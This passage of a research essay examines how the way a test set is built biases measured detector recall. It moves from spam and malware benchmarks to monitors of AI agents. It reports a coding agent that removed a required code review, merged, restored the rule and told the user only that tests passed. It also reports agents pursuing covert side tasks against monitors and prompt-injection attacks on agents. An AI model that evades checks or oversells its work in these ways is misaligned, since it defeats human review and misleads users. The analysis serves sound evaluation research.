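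In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results depend on the model used to select items, called the adversary. They modified AFLite to filter only the evaluation data. They trained simple classifiers on the training items and dropped an evaluation item if at least 75% of the classifiers labeled it correctly. Each of 18 language models served as the adversary on four datasets: SNLI, a similar dataset, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

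Stronger adversaries generally lowered every model's score. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of the model DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on the commonsense questions, where most models stayed far above chance. But the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary became stronger.

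When a model served as an adversary, helping to filter a test set, it nearly always fell several places in the ranking on that set and never rose, though the very weakest models had no room to fall. The version that filtered the set and the version that took the test were trained separately on the task and shared only a pretrained base model. A filter can therefore penalize close relatives of the adversary as well as the adversary itself.

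Rankings also changed from one adversary to the next when Phang and colleagues ignored these cases. They suggest that the filter may distort the comparison, or that the scores may have become noisy, since a few items can change the order of 18 models that all score between 35% and 45%. On the commonsense questions, where scores were more spread out, strong models still tended to rank above weak ones, though not in a stable order.

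Some of the difficulty may also come from the labels. On MNLI, average agreement among annotators was 88.5% for the full set and 73.2% for the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Filtering might be selecting subtle, ambiguous or mislabeled items, and we can't tell which from a model's accuracy.

Phang and colleagues ran smaller tests on ANLI and AdversarialQA, using models trained on ordinary data. About half the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, while the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, except the largest versions of DeBERTa. RoBERTa-Large, the model the item writers had been trying to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance, which is hard to explain except by how the items were chosen.

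AdversarialQA became harder for models in general as its adversary became stronger, but almost all models still got more than 10% of the answers exactly right. Phang and colleagues consider the evidence from these two datasets limited, because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries. They recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against using the adversary's own score to judge a dataset's difficulty.

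Replacing the single adversary with a panel of models does not remove the penalty. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a builder keeps a question if fewer than half of four models solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves it, the builder keeps the question only if the fourth model fails.

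On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, Li found that the penalty persisted when panel members answered in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one model family, models from that family that were not on the panel also scored slightly lower.

### From language tests to detectors

These experiments concern language understanding and coding, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about misbehavior detectors. But any detector tested only on its own recorded misses has a recall of zero, whatever the task. Selecting one detector's misses probably also lowers the scores of related misbehavior detectors, since many are the same few language models with different prompts, but this has not been tested.

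Recall also has no fixed minimum like the 33% accuracy that guessing gets on SNLI, so selecting hard attacks can push it close to zero when the allowed false positive rate is low. If builders select only the attacks for difficulty and draw the harmless cases normally, the false positive rate stays accurate and only recall is distorted. If they also collect harmless cases that caused false alarms, these hard negatives lower recall further.

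The closest experiment with AI detectors concerns hallucinations, meaning statements in an AI-written summary that the source text doesn't support. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark FaithBench by running five popular hallucination detectors on summaries by ten language models. They chose passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, and had people label the summaries. The 12 detectors they then tested had balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on good and bad summaries) between 45% and 58%, where guessing gets 50%. Bao and colleagues warn that their ranking of the detectors doesn't reflect how the detectors rank on all summaries.

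Scores near 50% partly result from selecting items on which detectors disagree. When two detectors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such items is 50% however good they are elsewhere. With five detectors, the average on a disputed item can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. This selection effect doesn't explain the low scores of detectors outside the original five, which suggests that many of the summaries were hard for detectors generally. But *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported that a newer model with a different prompting method reached 84% on FaithBench.

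### Hard malware

Malware researchers have built hard sets in other ways. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,095 Windows malware samples from reports that 14 security organizations published over five years. It included a sample only if an expert had analyzed it in detail and named its family, a group of malicious programs that share source code. Analysts tend to write such reports about notable attacks. Nearly a third of the samples came from groups or campaigns behind targeted attacks, while adware was scarce.

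Joyce and colleagues call MOTIF a "hard" dataset and say it reflects what security organizations consider most important, not what a user encounters on an average day. Their experiments test how well tools name a malware sample's family, not how well they detect malware. When a majority vote of antivirus products produced a family name, it was correct for 62% of samples. Leaving out samples tied to targeted attacks raised this only to 68%, so advanced attackers account for a small part of the difficulty.

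EMBER2024, a malware detection dataset of 3.2 million files by Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), has an ordinary test set and a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. When these files first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, none of the products flagged them. In a scan a month or more later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one.

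The dataset's own detector had an AUROC of 0.997 on the ordinary set and 0.954 on the challenge files, which means a random harmless file was about 15 times as likely to look more suspicious than a random challenge file as it was to look more suspicious than a random piece of ordinary malware. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more steeply, from 0.997 to 0.572. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and it falls when malware becomes rarer, even if the detector performs just as well. Malware makes up half the files in the ordinary test, but only 2% when the challenge files replace the ordinary malware. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 94% of the ordinary malware. If it had caught 94% of the challenge files too, its precision would still have fallen from 99% to 66%.

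EMBER2024 reports the two sets separately, so readers can distinguish the challenge score from performance on everyday malware. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents, similarly warns that its 350 deliberately difficult samples are for finding kinds of failure, not for estimating overall performance.

### Why builders still want hard cases

Supporters of hard test sets point out that an easy set can't distinguish good detectors from one another. Bowman and Dahl accept this and want benchmarks to be harder, larger or both. They note that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much data to detect reliably.

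In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) built harder tests to solve this problem. They trained a fairly weak detector, MalConv, on one malware family at a time and measured its recall, the share of samples it caught, on every other family. They then paired training families with test families so that MalConv's recall was close to 90%, 50% or 25%, and retrained four detectors on each split. The table gives the four detectors' accuracies in percent.

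| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.64 | 99.08 | 90.80 | 72.80 |
| Byte n-grams | 94.87 | 79.48 | 66.06 | 58.52 |
| MalConvGCT | 93.29 | 83.43 | 61.51 | 33.49 |
| MalConv | 91.14 | 85.88 | 63.81 | 44.73 |

XGBoost's lead over the next best detector grew from 5 percentage points on the ordinary split to 14 on the hard one, so a smaller test could reveal it. Patel and colleagues selected the hard cases with a weak model because using XGBoost could have made the test unfairly hard for an improved version of XGBoost. The other three detectors still changed places, which shows some of the instability that Phang and colleagues found. MalConvGCT, an extended version of the selecting model, lost the most.

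Hard cases may also matter out of proportion to their number. Suppose each of the 100 hard attacks in the hypothetical population does 50 times as much damage as any other attack. The detector catches 81% of all attacks, but those catches account for only 39% of the potential damage. That is lower than even the 59% it scored under the hard-leaning rule in the first section, so a hard test set could reflect the protection a detector provides better than a representative test set does.

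This defense holds only if builders choose or weight cases by harm, and a detector's failure to catch an attack doesn't make the attack harmful. MOTIF comes closer to this than AFLite or ANLI because security analysts chose its samples for their importance. But importance to analysts is only a rough guide to damage, and MOTIF includes no estimate of the harm each sample caused.

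## The case for testing on cases found in real use

Anyone who builds a test set by picking attacks, easy or hard, has to guess how common each kind is in practice. Some researchers avoid guessing by collecting traffic from real use and testing detectors on the bad cases they find in it.

If every bad case in the target population has the same chance of entering the test set, *w* in the formula from the first section is constant, so Cov(w,d) is zero and measured recall is right on average. Nobody has to define or rate difficulty, because real traffic already contains easy and hard attacks in the right proportions. It also contains the right proportion of harmless cases that look like attacks, so the measured false positive rate is realistic too. A designed test set could match this only if its designer already knew what real traffic contains.

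Spam filtering is well suited to testing on cases from real use, because spam is plentiful, recipients can usually recognize it, and mailboxes store most messages. Even so, several early public test sets did not reproduce anyone's real mailbox.

### Spam from one source, legitimate mail from another

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues introduced a set of emails called Ling-Spam in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. Publishing a user's mail would have violated that person's privacy, so they made an artificial mixture of real messages, combining 481 spam messages from one researcher's mailbox with 2,412 messages from Linguist, a moderated mailing list about linguistics.

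Mixing spam with messages from a linguistics mailing list probably made the test easier, because a filter could do well by learning to recognize linguistics. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concede that the list messages cover fewer topics than ordinary mail, but note that the list also carried job postings, software announcements and angry replies. When they treated blocking a legitimate message and missing a spam message as equally bad, their best filter caught 83% of the spam and wrongly blocked about 2 of the 2,412 list messages. An ordinary mailbox, with its newsletters and receipts, would likely have caused more false alarms.

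Enron-Spam, a later set, used email from employees of the energy company Enron, who wrote about more ordinary topics. But its builders also added spam from elsewhere, so a filter could still recognize legitimate mail by clues such as the company's name, which outside spam would rarely contain.

Other builders changed the difficulty of the legitimate mail on purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* describes a set called PU1, whose builders made it "tougher" by leaving out legitimate messages that a list of trusted senders would identify. This is sensible if the filter will run behind such a list and see only the remaining mail, but it exaggerates the false positive rate of a filter that sees all mail. The builders of the SpamAssassin collection instead sorted legitimate mail into easy messages and hard ones that look like spam. Researchers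 can report a false positive rate for each group, but the overall rate depends on how many of each the builders happened to collect.

### Replaying a mail stream

In 2005, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which organizes shared tests of search and text software, held a test that was closer to real use. Its spam track ran 53 filters on 318,482 messages from four collections. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes the aim as controlled experiments rather than finding a winner.

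Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes how each filter received the messages one at a time, in date order, and gave each one a verdict and a score. The test software then gave the filter the correct label, which it could learn from before the next message.

Replaying mail to a spam filter in the order it arrived preserves an important source of difficulty. The first message of a new spam campaign is hard to catch because the filter hasn't been trained on anything like it, while later copies are easier. If researchers shuffle the mail before splitting it into training and test data, the filter will usually train on some copies and be tested on the rest, so the whole campaign looks easy.

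Instant labels make the task easier than it is in practice, though, since users report mistakes late or not at all. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* later included a version of the test with labels for only the first 10,000 messages. The corpus contains all 75,419 messages that reached one server over three months, so its mix of mail is natural.

Three of the four collections from 2005 were private mailboxes. Their owners ran the filters themselves, and the participants never saw the mail. The fourth was public and partly artificial. Cormack and Lynam started with about 43,000 messages from Enron and added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They rewrote the headers so that the spam seemed to have reached Enron's server in 2001 and 2002, and replaced the recipients' names with those of Enron employees. They then ran two filters on the result, checked the filters' word lists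 for giveaways, and removed the handful they found, including incorrect uses of daylight saving time.

The table shows the percentage of spam that four filters missed when they wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate mail. The filters were the best entries from the four highest-ranked groups.

| Filter | Public collection | X's mailbox | S.B.'s mailbox | T.M.'s mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijsSPAM2 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
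| crmSPAM2 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 27.5 | 5.6 |
| lbSPAM2 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 28.5 | 20.5 |
| tamSPAM1 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 40.5 | 17.4 |

Cormack and Lynam had expected the public collection to give odd results, but concluded that it didn't, because it seemed to differ from the private mailboxes no more than those differed from one another. But their figures suggest that it was easier, since nine of the ten highest-ranked filters missed less spam on it than in any of the private mailboxes. The comparison is rough, because 0.1% of the legitimate mail is only 9 messages in X's mailbox and 6 in S.B.'s. Enron's mail may also simply have been easy to tell from spam.

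Real use may not supply one correct mix of difficulty. Among the private mailboxes, the filter crmSPAM2 missed 6% of the spam in one and 27% in another, so recall measured on T.M.'s mail would have been a very poor guide to recall on S.B.'s.

Natural cases also arrive without reliable labels. Cormack and Lynam started with rough labels, ran several filters, and had a person re-check every message on which a filter disagreed with its label. They then repeated the process with other filters. In X's mailbox, the first labels came from X's spam filter and the mistakes X had reported to it. Re-checking moved 421 messages from legitimate mail to spam. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to block about 4.5% of X's legitimate mail.

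Nobody rechecks a message when every filter agrees with its original label, so this process could miss some errors. Cormack and Lynam found no errors in X's final labels when they inspected later results. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) described a website where visitors checked the public collection's labels by sorting messages themselves.

### Malware in time order

Malware researchers have measured how much scores fall when a test follows the order of events. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,728 real Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and set three rules:

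1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

Researchers had often split apps at random instead, which usually puts other members of a test sample's malware family into the training data. The first rule brings back the harder cases, families the detector has never seen. The second rule stops a detector from distinguishing malware from harmless apps by their age, for example by whether an app uses newer Android functions.

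Pendlebury and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When they replaced random splits with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016, the score of the detector DREBIN fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and that of MaMaDroid from 0.83 to 0.32. New malware may not be the only cause, because F1 also drops if harmless apps change and set off more false alarms.

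The third rule doesn't affect recall, but it can greatly change an F1 score. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test data, MaMaDroid's F1 score with the data in time order was 0.96 instead of 0.32. A program that labeled every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

Even this rule requires a guess, because estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%.

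*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, found similar declines with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and that of a neural network using the same information about each app fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

The decline is sometimes less steep. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a time-ordered test on Windows malware in which a detector trained on three months of data kept an AUROC of at least 0.9986 in every later month. But AUROC barely reflected the harder cases. Malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of these samples, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. In two of the months, a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate gave 0.35% and 0.62%.

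Two datasets can follow all three rules and still differ in difficulty. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two such datasets over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored higher on the dataset that took its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from VirusShare, a malware archive.

Chow and colleagues tested the effect of mixing sources by collecting malware and harmless apps from both Google Play and other app stores. One detector, HCC, had an F1 score of 0.81 when all the apps came from Google Play. Its score rose to 0.94 when the malware came from one source and the harmless apps from the other, then fell to 0.08 when they swapped the two sources in the test data. The detector had mostly learned where apps came from, the same shortcut that spam filters could learn from Ling-Spam.

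The choice of test year can also change a detector's score, even when the data is equally real. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next. On the harder dataset, DREBIN's average F1 over the test year was 0.63 for 2017 and 0.80 for 2018.

### Misbehavior in real coding sessions

Comparable data on AI agents is scarcer. Even MALT's natural cases come from METR's evaluations, not from people using agents for their own work.

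In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misbehavior. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. In overselling, the agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its work without permission. For example, one agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into a project's main version. It removed the requirement, merged the code and restored the requirement. It had told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging.

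The researchers wrote a rubric for each behavior, with a decision procedure and worked examples, and had Claude Opus 5 judge every session. A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases Claude marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-made labels. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and then decide whether to overturn it.

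Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. At 1.9%, a researcher building a test set from real use would need about 5,300 random sessions to find 100 cases of severe monitor evasion. Those cases might not be very varied, because almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the study came from a single user's sessions. That user may have stood out only for having explicit review rules that agents could break.

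The checks mainly protected against false positives. The second model reviewed only sessions the first had marked as severe, so it could not catch severe cases the first had missed. The researchers also found lies by omission hard to detect because this required checking the whole transcript, and they chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. They called a case severe only when the transcript alone could prove it.

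These choices are reasonable ways to avoid exaggerating misbehavior, but they all favor conspicuous cases. A detector tested only on the flagged sessions would probably look better than it is.

### Cases nobody noticed

The main objection to natural test sets is that they can contain only cases someone noticed. The same problem causes verification bias in medicine. Doctors often reserve a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, for patients who screen positive. Many of the sick patients the screening test missed never have the examination, so nobody counts them as misses, and the test's sensitivity looks too high.

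Suppose a detector catches 600 of 1,000 bad sessions. Reviewers confirm all 600 but find only 40 of the 400 it missed. On the resulting 640 cases, the detector's recall is 94%, although its true recall is 60%.

X's mailbox seems to contain a real example. The 421 relabeled messages were apparently spam that X's own filter had let through and X had not reported. Scoring that filter against X's reports would have left out all 421 misses. But such cases need not be hard for every detector. At its submitted threshold, ijsSPAM2 missed only 0.34% of X's spam, or about 136 messages, so it must have caught at least 285 of the 421.

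In malware datasets, unnoticed cases can even count as harmless. When Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024, they labeled a file benign if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that every product still missed would have been labeled benign, and a new detector that caught it would have been marked as raising a false alarm. The "challenge" files avoided the benign label only because at least five products eventually recognized them.

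Researchers can avoid verification bias by reviewing a random sample of traffic, including sessions that raised no alarm. In the example with 1,000 bad sessions, a random tenth of all traffic would contain about 60 that the detector caught and 40 that it missed, which gives the correct recall of 60%. But reviewers have to read many harmless sessions to find those 100, and they will miss any sabotage that looks to all of them like an honest mistake.

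### What gets past a deployed filter

Natural cases can also be too hard. Once a detector is in use, it removes the attacks it can catch, and users see only the rest. In the hypothetical population from the first section, hard attacks make up 10% of all attacks but 37% of those that get past the detector. A test set built from user complaints would consist mostly of attacks the detector missed.

T.M.'s mailbox has a mild form of this problem. It contains all the mail one person received over about three years, except for spam that Gmail had removed from one of the accounts. The remaining spam from that account had passed Gmail's filter, so it was probably harder to detect than the spam Gmail had received.

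If a test set contains only attacks that got past an existing filter, whether it is biased depends on where the new detector will run. If the detector will run behind that filter, these are the attacks it needs to catch, and researchers should test it on them. If it will replace the filter, it also has to catch the easy attacks the filter was removing. Researchers then need unfiltered traffic, which the filter's operator may not have kept.

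Attackers' habits also depend on the filters they face. Virus Bulletin's *On the relevance of spam feeds* (2010) reports that in 2002 most email servers had no spam filter, so spammers had an easy job and spam varied little. A representative sample of that year's spam would have been an easy test, and a filter that passed it could still have performed poorly a few years later. A natural test set for AI agents likewise reflects the models and safeguards in use when researchers collected it. For example, MALT contains no natural sandbagging, but that is little evidence of how well detectors will catch sandbagging by later models.

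### Estimating missed cases from two detectors

If reviewing random traffic takes too much work, researchers can try to estimate the number of missed cases from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. For example, they mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose detector A finds *n*<sub>A</sub> bad cases, detector B finds *n*<sub>B</sub>, and both find *n*<sub>AB</sub> of the same ones. If the detectors work independently and all cases are equally easy to find, A should find the same share of B's cases as of all cases. The estimated total is then

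**N ≈ n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub> / n<sub>AB</sub>**

The estimate goes wrong when some cases are harder than others. Take 1,000 bad cases, of which each detector finds 800 with probability 0.5 and the other 200 with probability 0.05. Even if the detectors' mistakes are independent for any given case, the expected counts are as follows:

| | Easier cases | Harder cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
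| All cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by A | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Found by B | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Found by both | 200 | 0.5 | 200.5 |
| Missed by both | 200 | 180.5 | 380.5 |

The estimated total is 410 × 410 / 200.5, or about 838 cases. That implies a recall of 410/838 = 0.49 for each detector, but the true figure is 0.41. It also implies that about 219 cases were missed by both detectors, when the actual number is about 380.

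The error is another case of the selection bias described in the first section. The method tests A on the cases B found, and 98% of those are easier cases. Since both detectors have the same chance of finding any given case, *w* equals *d*. The bias is therefore the variance of *d* divided by its average, or 0.0324/0.41 = 0.079, the gap between 0.49 and 0.41.

Choosing two very different detectors does not guarantee a better estimate. Suppose B instead finds the 800 cases with probability 0.05 and the 200 with probability 0.5, while A stays the same. B now finds 140 cases, and A also finds 25 of them. The estimated total rises to 2,296, and A's estimated recall falls to 0.18, less than half its true value.

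The method works if B is a random review that catches every bad case it examines, because *w* is then the same for all cases. Researchers can also plant known cases in the traffic and count how many the detector catches, but the planted cases must be as hard to find as the real ones.

Researchers cannot detect the problem from the overlap alone. If there were 838 bad cases and each detector independently had a 0.49 probability of finding each one, the detectors would again find about 410 cases each and share about 200. Researchers who saw only those three counts could not distinguish this population from the one with 1,000 cases, in which both detectors missed 180 of the 200 hardest.

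## Whether keeping only successful attacks raises or lowers measured detection

A test set builder who has found every attack in a sample of traffic must still decide which ones to count. Many count only the attacks that reached their goal, because success is fairly easy to check and is the outcome people worry about. This success filter can raise or lower measured recall.

In the formula from the first section, a success filter sets *w* to 1 for attacks that succeed and to 0 for those that fail. If a share *p* of attacks succeeds, and a detector flags a share R<sub>s</sub> of the successful attacks and a share R<sub>f</sub> of the failed ones, the bias term becomes

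**bias from the success filter = (1 − p)(R<sub>s</sub> − R<sub>f</sub>)**

The filter flatters a detector that catches successful attacks more often than failed ones, and it matters most when most attacks fail.

Keeping only successful attacks could plausibly raise or lower measured detection. A successful attack has to change something, for example by sending a message or altering a file, and that change is evidence. A failed attack may leave nothing behind except text that the agent ignored, so R<sub>s</sub> would be higher. But if success takes skill, successful attackers may also be more discreet, while clumsy attackers fail and leave error messages and repeated attempts in the log. In that case, R<sub>s</sub> would be lower.

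Successful attacks can also be harder to detect for reasons other than the attacker's skill. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections that alter a detail of a task the agent is already doing, such as the amount of a refund. Some injections gave the agent a plain instruction, and others asserted a false fact about the current situation. With no defense, the false facts succeeded more often on average across five models. A defense that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of the plain instructions to 2.4%, but the false facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A test set made only from attacks that succeeded without a defense would contain a larger share of false facts than the full set of attempts, which would tend to lower measured recall.

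### Two miss rates from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in 100 runs and succeeds in 40, and a detector misses 10 of those 40. The detector's miss rate on successful attacks is 25%. To measure the danger this agent poses under this detector, we divide the same 10 undetected successes by all 100 runs, which gives 10%.

If a more capable agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and the detector misses 20 of those successes, the share of all runs that succeed undetected doubles to 20%, while the share of successful runs that the detector misses stays at 25%. Someone who looked only at the first figure might conclude that the better agent was harder to catch, when it had only succeeded more often.

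Neither figure gives the detector's recall over all 100 attempts, which also depends on how many of the 60 failures it flagged. That recall could be anywhere from 30%, if it flagged none of them, to 90%, if it flagged them all.

### METR's side-task experiment

A study METR published in January 2026 reports results both ways. METR gave each agent a main task and a side task, and told it to complete the side task without alerting a detector. The detector saw the main task and the transcript but not the side-task instructions, and estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. For each pair of agent and detector, METR set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

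The 6 main tasks take people between about 2 minutes and several hours, and the 9 side tasks take between about 10 seconds and 2 hours. The side tasks range from copying a line of text into a file to installing software with a known security flaw.

METR's main measure is the share of all runs in which the agent completed the side task and the detector raised no alarm, like the 10% in the example. This share was higher for more capable agents and lower for more capable detectors. METR measured capability by time horizon, which is roughly the length, in human working time, of the longest task a model can complete. When detectors could not see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the detector's helped predict how often the agent completed the side task undetected.

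METR then left out the runs in which the side task failed, which gives a figure equivalent to the 25%. This helps correct for refusals, because every refusal lowers the first measure even if the detector is useless. OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused some of the side tasks.

Among successful runs, detectors caught GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) 52% of the time on average when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could, according to figures that METR corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 72% and 78%. METR cautions against comparing the two agents directly, because keeping only successful runs leaves a different set for each. If an agent refuses or fails the conspicuous side tasks, its remaining runs are mostly inconspicuous, and it can look harder to catch than an agent that completes everything. METR also had to leave out transcripts that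 were too long for a detector to read, and it suspects that the shorter ones are easier to monitor.

For GPT-5, the success filter can't have changed measured detection much, because the model failed only 9% of its side tasks. If detectors without access to its reasoning caught 52% of the successes, they caught roughly 47% to 56% of all its attempts, depending on how many of the failures they caught. The range would be much wider for an agent that failed half the time.

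The study gives little evidence that successful attackers are discreet. METR found that agents rarely used sophisticated strategies and much more often behaved very suspiciously. The hardest side task, a puzzle that would take a person about two hours, was also among the easiest to detect, and GPT-5 caught nearly every run that solved it. The successes GPT-5 missed tended to involve side tasks that needed very little interaction with the computer. Keeping only successful attacks removes failed attempts at the puzzle, so the quick side tasks make up more of the test set. That would lower measured recall if the detector also flags most of the failed attempts.

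METR looked for a general link between task length and how easily detectors caught the agent, but found no convincing one. It attributes this partly to having few tasks and partly to using agents that had not been trained or carefully prompted for this kind of work. Noise could also easily have hidden a real link, since only about 6 of the 120 innocent runs determine the threshold, and some confidence intervals were around 50 percentage points wide.

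### Which attacks survive in AgentDojo

Prompt injections fail much more often than GPT-5's side tasks did, so a success filter removes a larger share of them. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and some of the data they read contains planted instructions. The benchmark automatically checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) collected recorded runs from five models, including 2,294 compromised runs and 4,987 unsuccessful attacks. Keeping only the successes would discard more than two thirds of the attacks.

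The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an older model, supplied 81.3% of the compromised runs, so recall on those runs mostly measures how well a detector catches hijacks of that one model. Some of the imbalance may come from how many attacked runs of each model were available, rather than how often attacks on each model succeeded. When Abbasi and colleagues reweighted the compromised runs to match the mix of models in the benign ones, one detector's AUROC rose only from 0.930 to 0.940, but other detectors could be more sensitive to the mix of models.

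They had also excluded runs with fewer than two tool calls. This rule removed 31% of the unsuccessful attacks but only 3% of the compromised runs, since a hijacked agent usually has to use its tools. Of the compromised runs, 101 involved attacks meant to stop the agent from working. AgentDojo counts these attacks as successful whenever the agent doesn't complete the user's task, so an agent that failed for an unrelated reason would count as hijacked.

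The filter's effect on recall depends heavily on what the detector reads. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The model receives the actions but not the data the tools return, so it never reads the injected text. The table compares two versions of AlignmentCheck with a crude rule that flags any run containing one of five stock phrases from the attacks. The last column combines the results for the two kinds of attack, weighted by the number of each.

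| Detector | Compromised runs flagged | Unsuccessful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | All attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 21.2% | 17.3% | 43% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Five stock phrases | 99.6% | 94.7% | 0% | 96% |

The success filter more than doubles AlignmentCheck's measured recall with either model, and barely changes the phrase rule's. AlignmentCheck looks for wrongdoing by the agent, and an agent that ignores an injection has usually done nothing wrong, so its lower recall without the filter doesn't mean that AlignmentCheck is a poor detector.

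Which attacks pass the filter also depends on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted injections in the files, settings and terminal output that 19 language models encountered as agents. The average success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the transcripts and 15.4% when programs checked for specific effects. Using the language model as the judge would therefore make the test set about 27% larger. The language model counted an attack as successful if the injection influenced what the agent did, so the additional cases may include agents that started to comply but didn't finish.

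Such half-finished attacks may be common. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites WASP, a benchmark of web agents in which injections diverted agents from the user's goal in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

### AgentDrift

AgentDrift is a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in which different degrees of success have separate labels. It covers email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. There are 4,000 ordinary benign runs, 1,500 hard negatives, 5,536 successful attacks, and 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses to follow it. The successful attacks come in three patterns:

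- In a full hijack (3,136 runs), every step after the injection serves the attacker.
- In a partial hijack (1,500 runs), the agent serves the attacker for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the user's task.
- In a delayed hijack (900 runs), the agent carries on normally after the injection and takes a single harmful step later.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, wrote each of these runs in full, including the tools' responses, so nobody had to attack a real agent. Because the model's instructions specified the outcome of each run, the dataset contains as many successes of each kind as its builders asked for, with one exception.

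The exception came from a program that checked each draft for format, for permitted tools, and for step labels that matched the intended outcome. It accepted 78.8% of 15,900 drafts. None of the rejected drafts had the wrong outcome, and 84% of them used a tool that the agent didn't have. For full hijacks in banking, the program rejected 2,160 drafts and accepted 256, instead of the planned 720. It accepted 91% of all other drafts. Llama kept writing hijacks in which the agent emailed data to the attacker, but the banking agents had no email tool. Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept the rule on permitted tools because adding email would have let attacks succeed by a route that the banking agents lacked.

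They then tested a deliberately simple detector, a logistic regression on six surface features such as the number of steps, the number of suspicious words, and whether the agent had contacted anyone outside the user's organization. It did very well on one kind of attack and badly on the others.

| Kind of run | Runs in test set | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 466 | 88.0% |
| Partial hijack | 231 | 8.2% |
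| Delayed hijack | 134 | 23.1% |
| Failed attack | 225 | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | 225 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary benign run | 600 | 10.5% |

On this dataset, a stricter success filter raises the baseline detector's measured recall. Recall is 88% if an attack counts as successful only when the agent keeps serving the attacker to the end. It falls to 55% if any harmful step counts as success, and to 48% if failed attacks also count as bad cases.

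Keeping only successful attacks would instead lower the baseline's recall if all of them were partial or delayed hijacks. The baseline flags 14% of these two kinds taken together, compared with 19% of failed attacks. Failed attacks set off the baseline fairly often because they still contain suspicious words, while a partial or delayed hijack may involve only one or two harmful steps in an otherwise normal run.

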